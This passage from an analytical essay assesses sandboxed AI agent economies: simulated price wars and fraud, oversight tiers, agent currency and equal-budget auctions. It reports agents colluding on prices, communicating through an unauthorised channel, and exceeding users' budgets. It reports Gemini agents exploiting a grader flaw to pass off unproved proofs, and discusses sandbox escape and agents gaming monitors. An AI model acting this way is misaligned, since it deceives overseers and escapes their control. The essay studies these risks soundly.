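| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most went bankrupt, and the survivor then raised its price. The GPT firms did much the same, but the Sonnet firms settled on a sustainable price. Each percentage comes from three runs with five firms each, so 87% means 13 of 15 firms.

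Karten and colleagues then told some firms never to sell below cost, whatever their competitors did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, only one in 15 went bankrupt. But when customers could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when every firm had the instruction. These failures are more likely to have come from the cheapest firm taking every customer than from selling below cost, since a firm with no customers would spend its $500 on overheads in 250 days. The bankruptcy rate therefore partly reflects the simulation's winner-takes-all rule.

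The Sonnet result could also be less healthy than it looks. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each has to charge about $1.33 a unit to cover its stock and overheads, ignoring the simulation's tax on cash. The Sonnet firms charged about $1.94. Karten and colleagues describe the margins as thin, but a competition authority might suspect that the firms had learned not to compete. Researchers have seen collusion in earlier experiments with simpler pricing algorithms and in Vending-Bench Arena, a test where frontier models run competing businesses. Agents may compete too hard or too little depending on the model and the market's rules, and an instruction that fixes one problem could encourage the other.

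The second market has 12 sellers and 12 buyers of used cars. One fraudulent operator runs three, six or nine of the seller accounts and advertises poor cars as good ones. Security researchers call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. Buyers vote on whether a car matched its description. When an account's reputation falls below 0.3 out of 1, the operator abandons it and opens another, which starts at 0.8.

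The operator took less than 5% of the revenue with three false accounts and, depending on which model the buyers used, between 10% and 17% with nine. Buyers avoided most of the fraud, but partly by buying less. They made about ten bids a round with three false accounts and six with nine. The rules also helped the operator, because a new account started with a much better reputation than the 0.4 to 0.5 that false accounts typically fell to. A real market could give newcomers a lower starting reputation, though this would somewhat disadvantage honest ones. It could also ask sellers for proof of personhood, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest for some payments to users.

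These experiments support three of the survey's risk factors: destabilising dynamics, information asymmetries and multi-agent security. They show that the failures can happen with language-model agents, but not how common they would be in real markets. Karten and colleagues acknowledge leaving out differences between products, among other things, and think real complexity would probably make the failures worse. That seems doubtful for price wars, because a firm with a distinctive product doesn't lose every customer to a rival charging one cent less. Neither market is connected to a wider economy, so the experiments don't test whether a crash among agents would spread to people.

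Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to keep prices stable. When some firms used it, 68% of the ordinary competing firms survived, up from none before the training. This suggests that well-behaved agents can protect a market without a barrier around it, although the trained model faced only opponents that didn't learn.

### The research fund of 2026

In June 2026, DeepMind and its partners announced a $10 million fund for research on multi-agent AI safety. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), gives more realistic test environments as the first priority. The other three are how networks of agents behave, the security of the protocols that connect them, and ways to monitor and control them. "Sandbox" here means a test environment, such as a simulated marketplace, and not an agent economy in the broader sense used in *Virtual Agent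 Economies*.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, each project could receive up to $1 million over one or two years, so the fund might pay for as few as ten large projects. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to choose the winners in the autumn.

The DeepMind paper seems to have influenced the fund only slightly. The funders name three works as their inspiration: the survey by Hammond and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety*, and a research plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. "Virtual Agent Economies" appears in a list of earlier work. The call for proposals doesn't name any of the paper's authors as organisers, although three of them contributed to the survey.

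The full agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers many of the paper's concerns, including reputation, false identities and market rules that encourage cooperation, and also covers collusion detection. It excludes unequal access to capable agents, which it treats as a separate agenda, so the fund won't support research on the inequality that the equal-budget auction is meant to correct. The funders also want to strengthen existing protocols such as A2A, because they think replacing entrenched systems would be harder. This fits the paper's call for open standards better than its idea of a separate agent currency.

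Rohin Shah thought agents might start to spread widely through the economy within a few months, according to The Executive Brief's *DeepMind funds $10M multi-agent safety research to stop an online anarchy moment*, which seems to draw on Heaven's article in MIT Technology Review. The published figures on agent payments don't show whether that spread has begun.

One objection to the fund is that Google is promoting agents while paying to study their dangers. Google started A2A and AP2, and it has a commercial interest in the research finding problems that engineers can fix. In the fund's favour, Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, and protocols such as A2A tend to put usefulness ahead of security, according to the agenda. Researchers can therefore use the money to expose weaknesses in Google's own protocol. But the rules exclude purely policy-oriented work and forbid lobbying, so the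 fund would not pay anyone to campaign for a law that slowed the deployment of agents.

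## Can the sandbox designs work?

Research paid for by the new fund may eventually show whether a designed agent economy could work. For now, the case for one rests on five assumptions: somebody can choose how permeable the economy is, agents and firms will join it, a separate currency will insulate it, equal budgets will give users equal bargaining power, and oversight can run at machine speed. The best evidence is about bargaining power and is mostly unfavourable, while hardly anyone has tested the separate currency.

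### Choosing how permeable the economy is

Tomašev and colleagues raise the first objection themselves, conceding that no single actor controls permeability and that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless. In December 2025, four of them and their DeepMind colleague Sébastien Krier published *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), which argues that general intelligence might first emerge from a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. They want sandboxed markets to be the first line of defence. This makes the sandbox's task harder, because it must contain a capable system that may try to escape as well as a market that may crash.

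They call the central difficulty the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but dangerous capabilities can escape through any channel that lets it do so. For example, an agent that can email a hotel can probably email anyone.

They propose gating the channels. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web, and people would check payments, code and messages before these took effect. Firewalls would also divide the market, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data. The authors think full insulation would protect people better but make the market too unrealistic to be of much use.

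They also doubt that human checks would be enough, since a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. Ordinary trade might overwhelm them too. If 10,000 agents each take ten actions an hour that affect the outside world, and each action needs a minute of review, every hour of trade creates 100,000 minutes of work, enough to occupy about 1,700 people without a break.

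Gates also cover only known channels. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

The best reply is that nobody has to choose the permeability of the whole economy at once. A hospital group or a grid operator can decide what agents in its own market may interact with, and Tomašev and colleagues expect such decisions to differ by sector. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for a single market with an owner, but weak for the open economy of shopping assistants that they consider the default. Even a single market needs someone trustworthy to operate its controls. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over those central controls and switch off the safeguards.

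### Getting agents and firms to join

Controlling access to a sandbox achieves little if agents trade elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might use sandboxes mainly for their better infrastructure, which lets others verify and audit each transaction. They add that the law could forbid dealing with unregistered agents.

In the later paper, Tomašev and colleagues themselves worry about adverse selection. Safety checks use computing power and take time, so a careful agent costs more or answers more slowly than a careless one. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they will choose the cheaper one, and careful agents will lose business. The paper proposes safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admits this is difficult because the risks of a complex task aren't always predictable. It also suggests that agents carry insurance priced according to risk and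 deposit a bond, which they would forfeit if they acted maliciously or negligently.

A certificate should work reasonably well for harms that fall on the buyer. Ana, the traveller in the earlier booking example, would probably pay a little extra for an assistant that is less likely to lose her $300. She has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to contribute to a market-wide crash, because almost all the benefit goes to other people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which the market undervalues verification because firms gain from speed while others bear the risk. It recommends that regulators first require incident reports and auditable records so that insurers can price the risk, but warns that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic effects of near-AGI systems.

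Tomašev and colleagues propose a tax on agents to address harms to third parties. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated such a charge in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their program gives every interaction a probability *p* of being beneficial and charges the agents a share of the expected harm, which is (1 − *p*) multiplied by the size of the harm. When the share was high, total welfare fell from 262 to −67, but the average harmfulness of the interactions that went ahead didn't change. The agents followed fixed scripts, so the charge couldn't change their behavior. Aiersilan and Savitt report better results when the system could adapt which interactions it accepted. A tax on harm seems likely to help only if agents, or the people who deploy them, respond to it.

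In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) builds on the worry raised in DeepMind's paper and argues for putting safety into the infrastructure, so that no agent can save money by skipping it. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain and a token for this purpose. The idea could end adverse selection within a market but might recreate it between markets, because a platform with compulsory checks would still have to compete with one that had none. Firms would probably join the safer platform if the law or their largest customers required it, and otherwise only if its other advantages outweighed the cost.

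### What an agent currency can insulate

Suppose a city runs a market in which delivery agents use credits to buy charging slots for their vehicles. The agents keep outbidding each other until the price of a slot rises from 5 credits to 500, and some run out of credits. The operator can cancel the trades or issue new credits. Nobody's bank balance changes, because no bank or shop accepts the credits. If the agents had been bidding with dollars, they could have emptied their users' accounts before anyone noticed.

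This protection weakens once people can sell credits for dollars. If a credit trades at $1, a firm with 10,000 credits has an asset worth $10,000 and may borrow against it. If the price drops to 20 cents, the firm loses $8,000, and its lender may lose money too. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want regulators to supervise exchange.

Even if exchanging credits for money were banned, agents may be able to resell what they buy with them, which "Virtual Agent Economies" doesn't seem to discuss. Credits are worth having only if they buy something useful, and if 80 credits buy an hour of computing time that sells outside for $40, a credit is worth about 50 cents despite the ban. Losses can also spread outside the sandbox without any resale, for example when parcels arrive late because the market for charging slots has stopped working.

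Partial insulation could still be worth having. If 1,000 users could each cash in at most $20 of credits a day, no more than $20,000 a day could leave the market by that route. An operator could also delay withdrawals or make credits expire. Tomašev and colleagues discuss similar limits for community currencies, such as banning exchange or setting a low cap on it. But each limit makes credits less attractive than dollars, which agents can already spend through AP2. The leakage problem applies to money too, because credits insulate the sandbox less as they become more useful outside it.

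"Virtual Agent Economies" also cites early work by Elokda and colleagues in which auctions using a self-contained digital asset gave promising results, as long as the agents could weigh the future consequences of conceding. This supports using credits to settle competing requests, as in the holiday example, but provides little evidence on whether credits would contain a crash.

### Equal budgets and unequal agents

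The auction comes from a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwrecked people divide an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. The auction continues until it passes the envy test, which it does when nobody prefers another person's bundle, including unspent clamshells, to their own. It can pass because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred another bundle could have bid for it.

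Tomašev and colleagues would replace the clamshells with agent currency and the island with shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The agents themselves would not be for sale, so users would still arrive with agents of different quality. They acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or get more from what they buy.

An invented example shows how this could defeat the auction. Users A and B have 100 credits each. A's skilled agent buys a dataset for 40 credits. B's weaker agent pays 80 for computing time. B values the computing time at 90 credits and the dataset at 70.

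| Bundle | Worth of the item to B | Unspent credits | Total worth to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's own: computing time | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| A's: dataset | 70 | 60 | 130 |

B prefers A's bundle, so the envy test fails even though the budgets were equal. If B's agent had bought the computing time for 60 credits, B's bundle would have been worth 130 and B would not have envied A.

B might never find out. The paper also offers a version of the test in which agents judge whether their users would prefer another bundle, but an agent that misjudged the bidding could easily misjudge this too.

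*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the study that DeepMind's proposal cites on unequal negotiators. One language model tried to buy a real product, such as a car, phone or house, from another. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o. Nine models played both roles against one another, using 50 products and five budget levels, with at most 30 rounds of haggling per negotiation.

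Zhu and colleagues estimated how much weaker agents lose by comparing prices in 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, using DeepSeek-R1 against itself as the baseline. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers received about 7% to 14% less. These figures are for the sale price, so the sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage. The results suggest that inequality between agents may hurt small businesses with poor selling agents more than shoppers with poor assistants, although "Virtual Agent Economies" mostly discusses the assistants.

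Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding their users' budgets, GPT-3.5 in about 6% of cases and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in about 12%. A spending limit outside the model could prevent this. Buyer agents won smaller discounts when their users gave them more to spend.

Those models are old, and newer ones bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gains, before counting the cost of delay. More capable models were more efficient and more reliable. But one side can still take most of a larger joint gain, and *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that exploitative patterns persist in frontier models.

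The closest test of equal budgets is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 for an agent to spend in a week-long market for their own belongings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, without asking anyone to approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus versions, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

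In the mixed versions, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

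The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A market operator relying on complaints might miss this kind of unfairness.

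Anthropic's volunteers were self-selected colleagues, and both models came from one company. The agents also haggled in pairs, whereas an auction with a common price for each item would leave less room for bargaining skill. An operator could also give everyone the same bidding agent. That would remove most of the difference in skill, but it would make the agents' mistakes more alike, and the auction's prices depend on those mistakes being independent. Equal budgets remove one advantage of wealth but don't produce equal bargaining power on their own.

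### Oversight at machine speed

Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight: AI monitors, automated adjudicators that can freeze an account or a transaction while they gather evidence, and human reviewers. If the automated tiers referred one in every thousand of the 100,000 hourly actions in the earlier example to the human reviewers, two people could handle the reviews.

The saving is real only if the automated tiers pick the right cases. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn where the limits are and stay just below them, for example by spacing out their transactions. They suggest keeping some triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. They also propose graded circuit breakers, which would first slow particular agents or raise their costs and could eventually pause all non-essential activity.

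A DeepMind experiment in 2026 showed how an automated check can fail. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message one another and read a shared library. An automated grader checked each submission, and the system added those that passed to the library. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and said any attempt would be rejected, but only the grader enforced this.

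In just under an hour, the agents legitimately solved 37 of the problems. Then one found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off an unproved conjecture as proved. The trick spread through the library in 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter of the agents audited the work, boycotted it or filed complaints. The objectors apparently could not stop the cheats, because the grader was the only means of enforcement.

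The grader was fast enough, but it applied a faulty test, and the library then spread the grader's mistakes to all the agents. The AI overseers in a market could fail in the same way. But the experiment had nothing like the second tier. Complaints from a quarter of the agents are a strong signal, and an adjudicator with the power to freeze the library might have stopped the spread. The result is stronger evidence against relying on one automated check than against using tiers.

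Other evidence favours enforcement over instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares simulated markets under three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and monitoring with penalties. According to Aiersilan and Savitt, enforcement reduced collusion much more than the written ban did.

Enforcement can also do more harm than good. In Aiersilan and Savitt's own simulations, strict rules cut welfare by more than 40% without making interactions safer, and circuit breakers that tripped too easily destroyed much of the system's value. The strict scenario also had a different mix of agents and higher stakes than the baseline, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the rules. Still, the finding is a reason to test the thresholds before relying on them.

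### Starting with small pilots

Tomašev and colleagues generally respond to doubts about feasibility by recommending small, supervised pilots as a start. Their *Distributional AGI Safety* again calls for prototypes, beginning with narrow and controllable uses, as the way to resolve the leakage problem.

A pilot on a university's energy grid could show whether the gates hold, whether the overseers freeze the right agents, and whether users envy one another's bundles. It would show much less about the first two assumptions, because a university can decide how open its market is and require every building to join. The pilot would also be too small to endanger the wider economy, so it could not show how well an agent currency contains a serious crash.

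It is unclear whether any regulator has run a pilot of this kind. Project Deal had real goods, equal budgets and a small group of users, but it was a company experiment with no agent currency or automated overseer. Anthropic says its hands-off approach isn't how people should deploy agents. Repeating the experiment with credits instead of dollars and a monitor able to freeze deals would not cost much, since the 69 budgets came to $6,900.
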